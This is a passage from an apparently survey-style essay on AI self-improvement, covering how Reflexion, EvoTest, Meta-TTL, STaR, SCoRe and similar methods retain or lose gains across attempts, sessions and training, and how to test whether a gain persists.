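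The result is therefore suggestive but falls short of L3. Both conditions start from the same agent, use the same search settings and are tested on tasks not used in the search, which is much of what Han and colleagues ask for, but there are no repeated runs. The choice of benchmark also left little room for a difference to appear, since ten generations of evolution with GPT had raised the mean on SWE-bench Verified by little more than a point. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, GPT's capability agent gained 11.2 points, but Yang and colleagues didn't run the fixed improver there.

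### Why a fixed loop might run out

Liu and van der Schaar give two reasons to expect a fixed improvement process to stop working. One is that tasks change. STaR trains a model on its own reasoning, keeping the attempts that reach the right answer, so somebody has to supply the answers. A skill such as fine movement has no answer key, so a person has to design a different training process for it.

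The other reason is that the learner changes. A new athlete improves quickly by correcting simple errors but later needs subtler coaching. Similarly, a fixed loop in which a model judges its own work suits the model at first but becomes less effective once the model's ability to produce solutions outpaces its ability to evaluate them.

They call the alternative intrinsic metacognitive learning. "Metacognitive" means that it concerns the agent's own learning, and "intrinsic" means that the agent, not a program written by people, makes the decisions. The agent would assess its abilities, plan what to learn and how, and then judge whether the plan had worked. Of their examples, STaR does almost none of this. Voyager does more, because it keeps track of its skills and chooses its own tasks, which worked better than following a curriculum designed by experts. But it never reconsiders how it learns.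 In Generative Agents, a simulation of a small town, the characters reflect on their experiences, and this changes their later plans.

These three systems do such different things that comparing them can't show that more intrinsic control leads to more progress, and Liu and van der Schaar say the hypothesis needs systematic study. The DGM's fixed-improver run, in which the gains tapered off, supports it. AlphaZero is evidence against the hypothesis, since it became superhuman at chess with a training procedure that never changed. Liu and van der Schaar could answer that their two reasons don't apply to chess, because the task stays the same and the rules always determine who has won, however strong the player becomes. Their argument is much stronger for an agent meant to keep learning across unfamiliar kinds of work.

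### A standard that few systems meet

The obvious objection to this standard is that it would exclude nearly everything now called self-improving. Liu and van der Schaar accept that premise, writing in 2025 that few systems, if any, tried to revise how they learn.

Some systems do fall into this category, though. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes Gödel Agent, which reads its own algorithm, tests itself, patches its code and continues with the patched algorithm. Yang and colleagues list SICA, *Hyperagents* and their own method as having an improver that evolves. They say the improver doesn't evolve in the DGM and HGM, because both propose modifications through a separate diagnosis procedure. Zhang and colleagues would presumably disagree about the DGM, in which the agent that implements each modification does evolve.

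This disagreement arises because an improver has several parts, and the standard doesn't specify how many must change. If every part must change, no current system qualifies. In *SelfSearch*, for instance, people wrote the two search directions and refined the agents' goals in pilot runs, and the agents couldn't edit the program that runs the model. Liu and van der Schaar don't require every part to change. They think an agent with complete control over its own learning might get stuck in unproductive loops or drift away from human values, and they recommend that people and agents share the decisions.

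Han and colleagues' L2 is more lenient, since revising a single part of the process can be enough. Eureka, which trains robots in simulation, uses a language model to write the reward, the program that scores a robot's behaviour during training. It revises the reward based on the training results, and the next policy learns from the revised version. Eureka's method of writing rewards can stay the same throughout, but the system has changed the reward, which is part of the process that produces the policy.

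On this reading, AlphaZero is hard to classify. Its training rule was fixed, but the network it trained also guided the search that generated its next training data. Whether AlphaZero improved its improver depends on whether the network counts as part of that improver. It seems to count under Han and colleagues' test, which is based on how a component is used. But many people would regard AlphaZero as ordinary learning with a fixed method, and the test doesn't classify it as clearly as it does the grasping robot.

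Even a lenient version of this requirement is too strict as a definition of self-improvement in general. A woman who learns French from one textbook, following the same routine every evening, has improved herself, although she is no better at studying than when she began. If she also discovers that she learns faster by talking to people, and changes her routine, she has improved how she learns. The word "recursive" adds this second kind of improvement, and Han and colleagues' terminology keeps it separate. A paper should have to meet this standard only if its title claims *recursive* self-improvement.

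The weaker standards also cover effects that matter to users but fall outside the inheritance requirement. A saved workaround can be unsafe, and a skill library can reduce computation, even if the improver doesn't change.

The any-gain view includes useful improvements that aren't kept. Niu and colleagues observe that deployed systems meet changing conditions, users with particular needs and problems of very uneven difficulty, which one fixed way of answering won't handle well. In robotics, a method called RMA lets a robot work out the conditions it is operating in and adjust its behaviour as it goes. A robot that adapts to an unfamiliar surface this way is at L0 if it discards the adjustment afterwards, but the adjustment may be more useful to its owner than a revised training procedure that would make the robot learn slightly faster next month.

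## Where an episode ends: retries, test-time training and long-running agents

Many language model methods keep something from one attempt to the next and discard it later, at a point that readers often have to work out for themselves. Whether the model appears to have learned anything therefore depends on when someone checks. Similarly, a robot that adjusts its walk to an unfamiliar surface still has the adjustment a minute later, but may lose it when it reaches firm ground or when its owner switches it off.

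### Reflexion's second attempt

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) lets agents learn from failed attempts without changing their weights. The agent attempts a task, and an evaluator (a simple rule, a set of tests or another language model) scores the attempt. If the attempt fails, a model reads the record of it and writes a short reflection on what went wrong and what to do instead. The system stores the reflection, resets the environment and starts a new attempt with the reflection in the context. This repeats until the evaluator accepts an attempt or the system stops retrying. The system usually keeps only the last one to three reflections so that they fit in the context window.

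In one example, an agent in a text-based simulated house had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. On its first attempt it searched the drawers, found the mug on desk 1 and picked it up. The lamp was on the same desk, but the agent went to desk 2 and tried twice to switch on the lamp it had left behind. In its reflection, it wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt it went straight to desk 1, took the mug and turned on the lamp. It ignored its own advice about the order, which didn't matter, but knowing where the lamp was in that room helped.

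Shinn and colleagues tested the agent on 134 household tasks of this kind, and it completed 130 of them within 12 trials. A baseline agent that could also start again, but without reflections, stopped improving after six or seven trials and ended about 22 points behind. On 100 questions from HotPotQA, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles, a GPT-4 agent's accuracy rose from 39% to 51%. In that test, however, the system used the answer key to decide which questions to retry, the practice that Huang and colleagues criticised. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, Reflexion solved 91.0%, compared with 80.1% for a single GPT-4 answer. But on WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent improved so little that the researchers stopped after four trials.

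In Shinn and colleagues' experiments, reflections carry over only between trials of the same task, although their name for the store of reflections, "long-term memory", suggests that they also carry over between tasks. On HotPotQA the agent kept retrying until it had failed three times in a row "on the particular task", and in the household tests it used its notes to search the same room more thoroughly. They report no test of whether reflections from one task help with another.

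Whether Reflexion produces a lasting gain therefore depends on what counts as an episode. Shinn and colleagues count each trial as one, so a reflection that helps with the next trial outlasts the episode that produced it. Chen and colleagues agree about what the system does, but they group it with Self-Refine as a way of refining outputs, and they hold that refined outputs disappear when the episode ends. Their view makes sense only if all the trials at one task form a single episode.

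### Fifty plays of the same game

Repeated attempts have since become a research subject, often called "test-time learning". *EvoTest* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark in which an agent plays the same text adventure 50 times in a row. These games describe a place in words, accept typed commands and award points for progress. Each play is an episode of up to 110 commands, and the 50 plays make up a session. The game always restarts from the same state, so any systematic rise in the score must come from what the agent has kept from earlier episodes.

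Their own method, EvoTest, leaves the weights alone and revises almost everything else. After each play, a second model reads the transcript and proposes several new configurations for the agent. A configuration has four parts:

- a prompt with strategic advice
- a memory of which actions raised the score in which situations, and which led nowhere
- settings such as how much randomness the model uses in choosing its words
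- routines that decide when to consult the memory and that condense the history of the game

To choose among the new configurations and the previous one, the system calculates for each

μ̂ + β √(log N / (1 + n))

where μ̂ is the configuration's average score so far, n is the number of times the agent has played with it, N is the number of plays completed and β is a constant. The second term favours configurations that the agent has rarely tried. The system can also return to the old configuration if a new one did well once by luck and then fails. On the game *Detective*, always taking the apparent best lowered the overall score from 0.94 to 0.68.

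The overall score is the average result of all 50 plays, as a share of the maximum. These figures are averages over six games played by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| What the agent carries from one play to the next | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.11 |
| Transcripts of earlier plays, as many as fit in the context | 0.13 |
| A running summary of all earlier plays | 0.25 |
| Written reflections (Reflexion) | 0.32 |
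| A revised configuration (EvoTest) | 0.47 |

He and colleagues acknowledge that the strategies EvoTest finds are a kind of "strategic overfitting to the current task instance". An agent that has learned where to find a key may fail if someone moves the key to another room. The experiments didn't test this, because the agent played each game in a separate session and could use only what it had learned there. The gain lasts for at most 49 further plays.

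This kind of gain can still be valuable. An agent that fills in the same supplier's order form every Monday only needs to master that form. But it would need to keep its configuration for months, and a different form might be as hard for it as the first one initially was.

### Keeping the method and discarding the lesson

Lou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *META-TTL*, built a system in which two things have different lifetimes. As in EvoTest, an agent attempts one task several times, and a second model, the meta-agent, revises it in between. Here the only part that changes is the agent's standing prompt:

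ρₖ₊₁ = f_φ(ρₖ, τ₁, …, τₖ)

In this formula, ρₖ is the agent's prompt on attempt k, τ₁ to τₖ are the records of the attempts so far, and φ is the meta-prompt, which contains the meta-agent's instructions for learning from those records. The revised prompt ρ lasts for one session on one task. A session has six attempts in the text adventures and three in the tests of web browsing and customer service. φ stays the same for every task.

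Lou and colleagues optimised the meta-prompt before the final tests. In each round, a model studied a complete session and proposed a change, which the system kept only if it improved sessions on validation tasks. After 12 to 15 rounds, costing $30 to $70 per benchmark, they froze the meta-prompt. It contains advice about how to learn, such as working out whether the agent ignored its guidance or the guidance was wrong, and recording the conditions under which a successful trick worked.

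They then tested the system on games, websites and a customer-service domain that the optimisation had not used. The score is again a share of the maximum, but later attempts count for more.

| Weighted score on material outside the training domains | No learning | Meta-agent with an unoptimised meta-prompt | Meta-agent with the optimised meta-prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three text adventures | 0.228 | 0.286 | 0.414 |
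| Two websites | 0.694 | 0.722 | 0.766 |
| Customer service for a telecoms company | 0.272 | 0.433 | 0.583 |

Both versions use the same models, so the difference between the last two columns comes from the meta-prompt. Meta-TTL keeps an improved way of learning and discards what it learns about each task, whereas Voyager, the Minecraft agent, keeps its skills but always learns them in the same way. The usual test for a lasting gain, first-attempt accuracy on a new task, would not detect Meta-TTL's improvement, because the meta-prompt has no effect until the first attempt is over.

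With the same meta-prompt but a much smaller Qwen model in both roles, the system still scored 0.201 on the three unseen games, against 0.094 without learning. But this test didn't include an unoptimised meta-prompt, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the optimisation.

The starting point of the observation also matters. Between the start of the optimisation and the final tests, the system acquired a better way of learning and kept it. But the finished system begins every task exactly as it began the first, even after a year of use.

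### Weights that last for one question

The method in *Self-Improving LLM Agents at Test-Time*, the paper that explains self-improvement as sharpening, changes the model's weights for one question at a time. The tests concern tool use, where a model has to choose the right function to call and fill in its details. The method has four steps:

1. The model assigns a confidence score to each available action, on a scale where the scores add up to 1. If the best action leads the second best by less than a threshold (0.95 in the main comparison), the system treats the question as uncertain.
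2. The model writes a new question similar to the uncertain one, together with an answer. It has no answer key for either.
3. The system trains the model on this one example. It uses LoRA, a technique that adds a small set of extra weights and trains only those.
4. The model answers the original question, and the system restores the original weights.

The system raised the average accuracy of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights from 54.7% to 60.1% across four benchmarks. A majority vote of five answers, which changes no weights, reached 58.1%, and the two methods together reached 61.9%. On one benchmark of 294 questions, the system judged 190 to be uncertain, so it trained and then discarded a set of temporary weights for each of those.

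All these figures measure accuracy on the question that prompted the training. If methods are grouped by whether their gains last, this one therefore belongs with drafting and revising, even though it changes the model.

### Agents that run for days

In the experiments above, the researchers decided when a session ended. When agents do real work, a session often has no clear end. Suppose an agent spends four days moving a company's software to a new version of a programming language, fixing 300 bugs in the process. Its conversation outgrows the context window dozens of times. Each time, the scaffold prompts the model to summarise its progress, clears the context and continues from the summary. This is called compaction. On the first morning, the agent discovers that the tests need a certain time zone, and the summaries preserve this fact through to the fourth day.

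If every compaction ends an episode, the agent has made a persistent gain, because the summary it kept when its context was cleared helps it solve later bugs faster. If the four days are one episode, it has only corrected itself within that episode. Neither way of counting is obviously wrong. Keeping a summary can help a lot. In He and colleagues' games, an agent with a running summary scored more than twice as high as one that kept nothing, while raw transcripts barely helped. But if the scaffold deletes the summary when the job is finished, the agent will have to find out about the time zone again on the company's next project.

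Niu and colleagues offer a rule for part of this problem. A system learns from feedback only if the feedback leads it to change something it can write to, such as its weights or an external memory, and it uses the changed version afterwards. They exclude temporary state that changes as a normal part of producing an answer, such as the intermediate calculations a model stores while it writes. So a lengthening conversation isn't learning, but saving a note because a test failed is. A compaction summary is harder to classify, since the scaffold writes it deliberately but does so when space runs out, whether or not the agent has learned anything.

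Memory files outlast the session, but many belong to one project, customer or computer. Like the shopping assistant's saved postcode, their contents are no help outside it.

An agent that never stops running has no natural boundary, but a tester can create one by copying the agent's files and weights, starting the copy with an empty context and giving it a new task. If the copy does better than the agent did on equally hard tasks on its first day, that suggests the agent has gained something that would survive a reset.

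### Whether a scale makes the requirement arbitrary

In their survey of methods that improve a system while it is in use, Chen and colleagues treat persistence as a matter of degree: refined outputs disappear at the end of the episode, test-time updates to the weights last for a session, and changes to the scaffold accumulate indefinitely.

The ordering is useful as a first guess, but individual methods don't always follow it. The temporary weights in *Self-Improving LLM Agents at Test-Time* last for one question, which is shorter than a session. Chen and colleagues' definition of test-time training allows for this, since it covers updates for "the current query or session". EvoTest and Meta-TTL change the scaffold, and under the ordering those changes should accumulate indefinitely, but both systems drop them when the session ends. How long a change lasts depends on the rule for discarding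 it, and a researcher can attach any rule to any kind of change.

A critic of the lasting-gain view could argue that if persistence comes in degrees, it is arbitrary to count a gain that survives a session but not one that survives only an attempt. The worry is partly justified, because almost any gain is persistent if episodes are defined to be short enough. If each draft in Self-Refine were an episode, the second draft would benefit from feedback on the first, and Self-Refine would have a lasting gain. The lasting-gain view would then exclude almost nothing that the any-gain view allows.

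But a quality can come in degrees without being arbitrary. Watches resist water to different depths, and the term "water-resistant" is still useful because the maker states the depth. Similarly, the claim that EvoTest's gains last across repeated plays of one game and end with the session is precise, and anyone can check it. The boundaries are also definite events. A program clears the context, restores the weights or loads the original prompt, and a reader with the code can find the line that does it.

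So the best reply to the critic is to state where the episode ends, as Han and colleagues ask of robot studies, and then to ask what carries over past that boundary. Four boundaries cover most of the cases here. The next attempt repeats the same task from the same starting point. The next task is a different one in the same session. The next session begins with an empty context after the system restarts, and the next version begins when a developer replaces the model or the agent.

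| What the system keeps | Next attempt | Next task | Next session | Next version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine: drafts and comments | No | No | No | No |
| Test-time self-improvement: temporary weights | No | No | No | No |
| Reflexion: reflections | Yes | No | No | No |
| EvoTest: revised configuration | Yes | No | No | No |
| Meta-TTL: the agent's revised prompt | Yes | No | No | No |
| Long-running agent: compaction summary | Yes | Yes | No | No |
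| Note-taking agent: memory file | Yes | Yes | Yes | If someone copies it |
| Meta-TTL: optimised meta-prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes | If someone copies it |
| Voyager: skill library | Yes | Yes | Yes | If someone copies it |
| Darwin Gödel Machine: edited code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The entries describe how the researchers ran each system or, for the summary and the memory file, how such systems usually work. Which boundary matters depends on the user. For the weekly order form, an improvement only has to carry over to the next attempt, provided the configuration is still there the following Monday. A company that wants an agent to become a better programmer needs gains that carry over to the next task and the next session. When a paper calls an agent self-improving without naming a boundary, most readers will probably assume the gains carry over at least that far, but those of Reflexion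 and EvoTest, as tested, don't.

A "yes" in the table means only that the information is still there. Saving Reflexion's reflections to a file and loading them for every new task would change some of its entries to "yes". But an agent that followed the note that the lamp is on desk 1 would go to the wrong desk in another house.

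## Turning temporary gains into lasting ones by training

A note that the lamp is on desk 1 helps in only one house, but training a model on a good solution to a maths problem can help it solve other problems. This is the most practical reason to connect correction with lasting self-improvement. Voting and revision can produce better answers than a model's first attempts, so they can also produce better training data. What the model learns from that data is stored in its weights, which remain after the reset.

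### Finding answers worth training on

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, started with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, a large set of questions with known answers and about ten worked examples. Their method repeats four steps:

1. The model sees the worked examples, then writes out its reasoning and an answer to every question.
2. The system discards every attempt that reached the wrong answer.
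3. For each question the model got wrong, the system reveals the right answer and asks for reasoning that leads to it. If the model succeeds, the system keeps the reasoning and removes the hint, as if the model had needed no help.
4. The system trains the original model on all the reasoning it has kept, and the trained model begins the next round.

Without the third step, the model learns only from questions it can already answer, so it stops improving when it stops solving new ones.

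On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, STaR raised GPT-J's accuracy from 36.6% to 72.5%. When trained on answers without reasoning, GPT-J reached 60.0% and a GPT-3 model 30 times larger reached 73.0%. On the GSM8K maths problems, STaR raised GPT-J's accuracy only from 3.1% to 10.7%. All these scores come from a single attempt at each question, so the gains last. The scores may be slightly too high, because Zelikman and colleagues trained until the score stopped rising and reported the best result.

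STaR uses an answer key, as the early self-correction experiments did, but only during training, so the finished model answers new questions without one. A bigger weakness is that STaR checks only the final answer. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so a guess is right about 20% of the time, however bad the reasoning. When Zelikman and colleagues made the model's attempts more random to collect more correct answers, more of those answers came with faulty reasoning, and the trained models performed worse.

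In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) trained PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, without an answer key. PaLM answered each training question 32 times, and the system took the most common answer as correct. In one of their examples, a family orders a $10 appetiser and four $20 main courses and adds a 20% tip. Two attempts reached the correct total of $108, and one left out the appetiser and reached $96. The system then trained PaLM on the reasoning from the two attempts that agreed.

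This method gives some protection against wrong majorities. Each question adds one piece of reasoning to the training data for every attempt that reached the winning answer, so it adds 30 if 30 of the 32 attempts agree but only nine if the winning answer got nine votes. Wang and colleagues, who introduced the voting method, had suggested that weak agreement indicates low confidence. Huang, Gu and colleagues confirmed that answers with more votes were more often right, so wrong answers supplied relatively little of the training data.

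| PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K | One answer | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| After training | 73.5% | 82.1% |

After training, a single answer was almost as accurate as a vote of 32 had been before, and a vote of five was more accurate. Training on the winning answers without their reasoning raised single-answer accuracy only to 61.6%. Part of the gain carried over to tasks that had supplied no training data. When Huang, Gu and colleagues trained PaLM on six question sets and tested it on six others, its accuracy rose on all the new sets. On one set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, it rose from 68.8% to 79.2%, but on another such set it rose only from 79.1% to 80.1%.

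They also trained smaller models on PaLM's winning answers. The 62-billion-weight model rose from 29.7% to 57.4% on GSM8K, slightly better than the original large model. This is useful, but the small model did not improve itself, just as AutoGPT did not improve itself by using Voyager's skill library.

More recent work trains models on other kinds of temporary gain. The training half of Wu and colleagues' 2026 method, mentioned earlier, uses refined answers instead of votes. *Self-Evolving Agents Through Privileged Retrospective Distillation* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that attempt each task only once and have no answer key, so they have nothing to vote on or filter. After each task, the same model reviews its decisions using information it lacked when it made them: what happened next, its own reflections, examples from similar tasks, and lessons from earlier successes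 and failures. It then assigns new probabilities to the words it wrote. The model is trained to produce those probabilities without the hindsight, and the trained agent attempts more tasks.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion weights. The largest relative gain over the original model was 59.7%, enough to take an agent from completing 40% of its tasks to about 64%. The agents improved a lot on simulated household tasks, but their scores barely changed from round to round on SearchQA, where they answer questions by searching. One likely reason is that the record of a household task shows whether an action worked, such as whether a lamp came on, while a search record often doesn't show whether the final answer is right.

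### The generation-verification gap

Training on selected answers helps only if the selected answers are better than the model's usual ones. In *Mind the Gap*, Song and colleagues turn this into a measurement. Let J(f) be the average score of model f, and let f[w] be the same model after a verifier has filtered its answers, so that only the approved ones count. The generation-verification gap is

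gap = J(f[w]) − J(f)

In self-improvement, the model is its own verifier. If training reproduces the filtered answers with an error of at most ε, the new model's gain satisfies

J(f_new) − J(f) ≥ gap − ε

Majority voting raised PaLM's accuracy by 17.9 points over single answers. Training raised the accuracy of single answers by 17.0 points, only about 0.9 points less than the gain from voting.

Song and colleagues measured the gap in several families of models by sampling 128 answers per question and having the model judge each one. On maths problems, the smallest models had no gap under nearly every judging method, so they could not improve themselves even though they solved some of the problems. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, a Qwen model with 72 billion weights answered 41% correctly, and filtering added less than a third of a point. This makes sense, because a model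 that never learned a fact can't recognise it either, and it fits Zhou and colleagues' flat results on SearchQA. On small sudoku puzzles, the same Qwen model solved only 8.8%, but filtering added 17 points. A sudoku is easy to check once you know how, but smaller models gained nothing from filtering.

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) use training to make the gains from sharpening last. Sharpening, as described earlier, shifts a model's output towards answers it would itself rate highly. A model may write the best solution to a problem only once in 50 attempts, yet give that solution a higher probability than any of the other 49. Training can make the model produce it more often. A system could draw 50 responses and select the best every time someone asks a question, or do this once for each training question and train the model on the selected responses.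 The second method moves the computation needed for selection from every later question to a single training run, which the researchers describe as amortising that computation.

They tested this by drawing 50 responses to each training question and training on the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. A small Phi model's accuracy rose by 19.2% in relative terms on MATH, a set of difficult maths problems, but by only 1.8% on the easier GSM8K. A Mistral model gained 8.9% on MATH, with a margin of error of 5.6. They chose these combinations of model and task because selection already worked well on them, so other combinations would probably gain less.

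Sharpening also depends on how often the model already produces the best response. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples any such method needs grows in line with

C = E[1 / π(y* | x)]

where π(y* | x) is the model's probability of giving the best response y* to question x, and E is the average over questions. If that probability is always one in 50, C is 50, and if it is one in a million, C is a million and ordinary sampling is hopeless. Training doesn't have to make the model certain, though. Once the best response has a probability above one half, always taking the likeliest next token is guaranteed to produce it.

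### What selection is worth, and when training pays for itself

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering any question correctly and answers each question five times. All five answers are wrong with probability 0.7⁵, or 16.8%, so a perfect checker can find a right answer 83.2% of the time. If training reproduced these selections exactly, the model would reach about 83% with a single answer and no checker. If ε were ten points, it would reach at least 73%.

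The result depends heavily on how the system makes its selection.

| How the system chooses among five answers (each right 30% of the time) | Chosen answer is right |
|---|---|
| A perfect checker | 83% |
| A vote, if all the wrong answers are different | 54% |
| A vote, if all the wrong answers are the same | 16% |

In the last row, training on the winners would cut the model's accuracy from 30% to about 16%, and the damage would last.

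The 83% figure also holds only if every question is equally hard. If the model is right 60% of the time on half the questions and never on the other half, its average is still 30%, but five attempts and a perfect checker raise it only to 49%. If it always solves 30% of the questions and never the others, extra attempts add nothing and there is nothing new to train on. So 83% is the most that best-of-five selection can achieve from an average of 30%.

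To find out when training pays for itself, let one generated answer cost one unit. A developer draws N answers to each of n training questions, and the training run costs T. Afterwards, the system needs one answer per question instead of N, which saves N − 1. The cost is recovered after

Q = (nN + T) / (N − 1) questions

Suppose a system generates five answers to each of 10,000 training questions, and the training run uses as much compute as generating 50,000 answers (both figures are invented). The total compute is then equivalent to 100,000 answers. Training saves four answers on each later question, so it recovers this compute after 25,000 questions. If the system stops generating as soon as it finds a right answer, it needs only 2.8 answers on average, both when collecting data and in use, and recovering the compute takes about 44,000 questions.

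Huang, Gu and colleagues' experiment allows a rough estimate of the break-even point. GSM8K has 7,473 training questions, so generating 32 answers to each makes about 239,000 answers. They trained for 10,000 steps on 32 examples at a time, or 320,000 examples. Assuming that training on an example takes three times as much compute as generating an answer, the whole process takes as much compute as generating about 1.2 million answers. Each later question needs 31 fewer answers, so the break-even point is about 39,000 questions. It is about 18,000 if the ratio is one instead of three, and about 111,000 if it is ten.

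A popular chatbot could receive that many maths questions quickly, but GSM8K's test has only 1,319, and voting on all of them takes about 42,000 answers, far fewer than the training uses. The savings must also make up for the computation used in training before the developer replaces the model, since the next model won't contain the change unless somebody repeats the training.

The estimate treats a trained model's single answer as equal to the selected answer it replaces, which is nearly true for PaLM. But a system with a perfect checker can also detect when all five attempts have failed and report it. Unless the developer keeps the checker, the trained model in the example would be wrong 17% of the time without any warning.

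### Training the habit of correction

The methods so far aim to improve the first attempt. Researchers have also trained models to make better use of a second attempt. One theoretical reason to do this is that training can't generally replace computation that has to happen in sequence, according to research cited by Huang, Block and colleagues. Training can more easily replace a vote among several attempts, because the attempts are independent and could all run at the same time.

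Qu and colleagues developed RISE (Recursive Introspection). The model attempts a problem, and the system pairs its attempt with a better answer, which is either from a stronger model or the best of several new attempts by the same model. Training then teaches the model to produce the better answer after seeing the earlier attempt, giving more weight to correct answers. In use, the trained model retries without being told whether it was right, and the system takes a vote over its attempts so far.

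With help from a stronger model, RISE trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to score 37.3% on GSM8K at the first attempt and 55.0% after five. The gain was 6.3 points by the second attempt and 13.4 by the third. Five attempts with correction scored higher than a vote over five independent answers, which gave 51.0%. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 learned only from its own answers, its first-attempt accuracy rose from 45.3% to 65.6%. Five sequential attempts then added 8.2 points, to reach 73.8%, compared with a gain of 7.2 points before training. Training therefore improved this model's first answers far more than its correction. A vote over five independent answers reached 80.7%, higher than the five sequential attempts.

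Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, identified a reason why correction is hard to teach. A model that earns a reward for right answers can do well in training by getting its first answer right and then repeating it. It never learns to correct itself. Their method, SCoRe, discourages this in two stages. In the first, the system rewards the second answer while keeping the first close to what the original model would have written, so the model has real mistakes to practise on. In the second stage, it rewards both answers and adds a bonus

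α(r₂ − r₁)

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model gains α if it corrects a mistake, loses α if it spoils a right answer, and gets no bonus for leaving things as they were. The training uses an answer key, but the tests don't.

| Gemini models | First attempt | Second attempt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, before training | 52.6% | 41.4% | −11.2 |
| MATH, trained on single answers only | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |
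| MATH, trained with SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
| HumanEval, before training | 53.7% | 56.7% | +3.0 |
| HumanEval, trained with SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | +12.2 |

The second row shows that answering and correcting are separate skills. Training on single answers produced the best first attempts on MATH, but reviewing those answers still made them worse.

On MATH, SCoRe improved self-correction mainly by making the model less likely to spoil right answers. Before training, the second attempt fixed 4.6% of the problems and spoiled 15.8%. After training, it fixed 5.8% and spoiled 1.4%. On the 500 test problems, the trained model's second attempt corrected 29 answers and spoiled seven, a net gain of 4.4 points. These counts are small, but the difference between them is too large to be luck. Kumar and colleagues also tested whether corrections help when the model gives 32 answers per problem.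 Voting on 32 independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while voting on 16 answers and their 16 corrections raised it by 10.5, so the corrections helped more than extra independent answers did.

They trained the model for only one round of correction and warn that further rounds may work less well. But if the rates stayed constant, the earlier formula for repeated correction implies that the original model's accuracy on MATH would fall towards 24%, while the SCoRe model's would rise towards 86%. In practice the rates would probably change, since the model would fix its easiest mistakes first.

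SCoRe's lasting gain, like a reasoning model's, is a skill stored in the weights. The model keeps its ability to correct answers, but each correction is lost when the context is reset. Unlike training on PaLM's votes, SCoRe leaves the model needing extra computation to correct its answers to later questions.

As with Meta-TTL, this gain may not show up in first-attempt accuracy. On HumanEval, the SCoRe model's first attempts were slightly worse than the original's, while its second attempts were eight points better. To detect the gain, a tester has to start both models fresh, let each correct itself once, and compare the results.

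### Checkers, repeated rounds and engineers

When the cycle of selection and training is repeated, actual models stop improving much sooner than the example above would suggest. In that example, a model that reached 83% on every question could answer five times again, and a perfect checker would then find a right answer more than 99.9% of the time. When Song and colleagues repeated the cycle on GSM8K with Qwen models that judged their own answers, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate in models of 7 to 72 billion weights.

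They suggest this happens because the models' answers become less varied. After each round, the models were more likely to solve a problem within a few attempts but less likely to solve it within many. A model that judges its own work may reject a correct answer because it is unusual. Suppose it gives the right answer to a question 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. A vote picks the wrong answer, training makes that answer more common, and the right answer may hardly appear in the next round. Training also stores the error in the weights, so it affects every user instead of occurring once for one user.

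An outside checker, such as a test suite or a proof checker, avoids relying on a model to judge its own mistakes, but it limits the method to tasks where such a checker exists. It can still accept a right answer reached by bad reasoning, as STaR's filter did, so a better checker has to judge the steps as well as the result.

Some measured gains don't come from better reasoning. In Song and colleagues' experiments, two of the smaller models gained more in the first round than expected from the gap because they had learned to write their answers in the format the test required. This kind of gain lasts, and users may welcome it, but in an ordinary before-and-after comparison it would look like better maths.

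All these methods also rely heavily on people. Zelikman and colleagues supplied the questions, answers and worked examples, and limited the length of later training rounds to keep the time manageable. Huang, Block and colleagues tried several training settings and reported the best version of each model. Zhou and colleagues' agents improved by up to a further 44.7% in relative terms when a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, changed how the system assembled the hindsight. Changes were kept or rejected based on a score from the environment. In that version, part of the improver changes from round to round, but another model proposes the changes.

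Methods that rely on this help still qualify under Ren and colleagues' definition, but not under stricter ones that require the system to apply and check its own updates. The amount of help varies. Once somebody has set up STaR, a simple program can run its rounds without further human decisions, whereas engineers at a company that updates its chatbot every few months may choose the data, start the training run and decide whether to release the result.

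In STaR and in Huang, Gu and colleagues' method, selecting good answers and training on them form a loop. Selection supplies the better answers that training needs, and the trained model makes better selections possible, at least for a round or two. In SCoRe, training improves later corrections, but those corrections don't feed back into training. Ordinary correction in a deployed product is also separate from training unless the developer collects the results and trains on them.

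## Testing whether a claimed gain persists

An agent that saves notes, or a model that trains on its own answers, can score higher after a month without having learned anything, because the later tasks may have been easier or the system may have been lucky. A persistent gain comes from something the system kept, so it can be tested by removing what was kept and checking whether the score drops.

### The basic experiment

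The experiment has four steps:

1. The agent works through a set of tasks and saves whatever it normally saves.
2. The tester clears the agent's context.
3. The agent attempts new tasks with its saved material available.
4. The same agent attempts the same new tasks, again from an empty context, but without access to anything it saved.

The run in step 4 is the persistence-off control. If S_on is the average score in step 3 and S_off is the average score in step 4, the gain is

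Δ = S_on − S_off

When a system trains its weights, the control is the model before training. Where the reset boundary falls determines how lasting a gain the experiment can detect.

Suppose the note-taker from the earlier example solves 60% of its tasks in the first week and 66% in the second. If a copy without the notes also solves 66% in the second week, the tasks had become easier and the notes didn't help. If the copy solves only 55%, the tasks had become harder and the notes added 11 points, almost twice the 6-point gain between the two weeks.

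### Agents with and without their memories

Xue, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *PAST-Bench*, ran this experiment on personal agents, which work for the same user over many sessions and keep memories, skills and records of past conversations. Their benchmark has 204 episodes in 26 scenarios. Each scenario is a series of seven to nine episodes, and every episode starts in a new session with an empty context. The scenarios test four abilities:

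- Memory (5 scenarios, 41 episodes): remembering a preference, a constraint or an exception.
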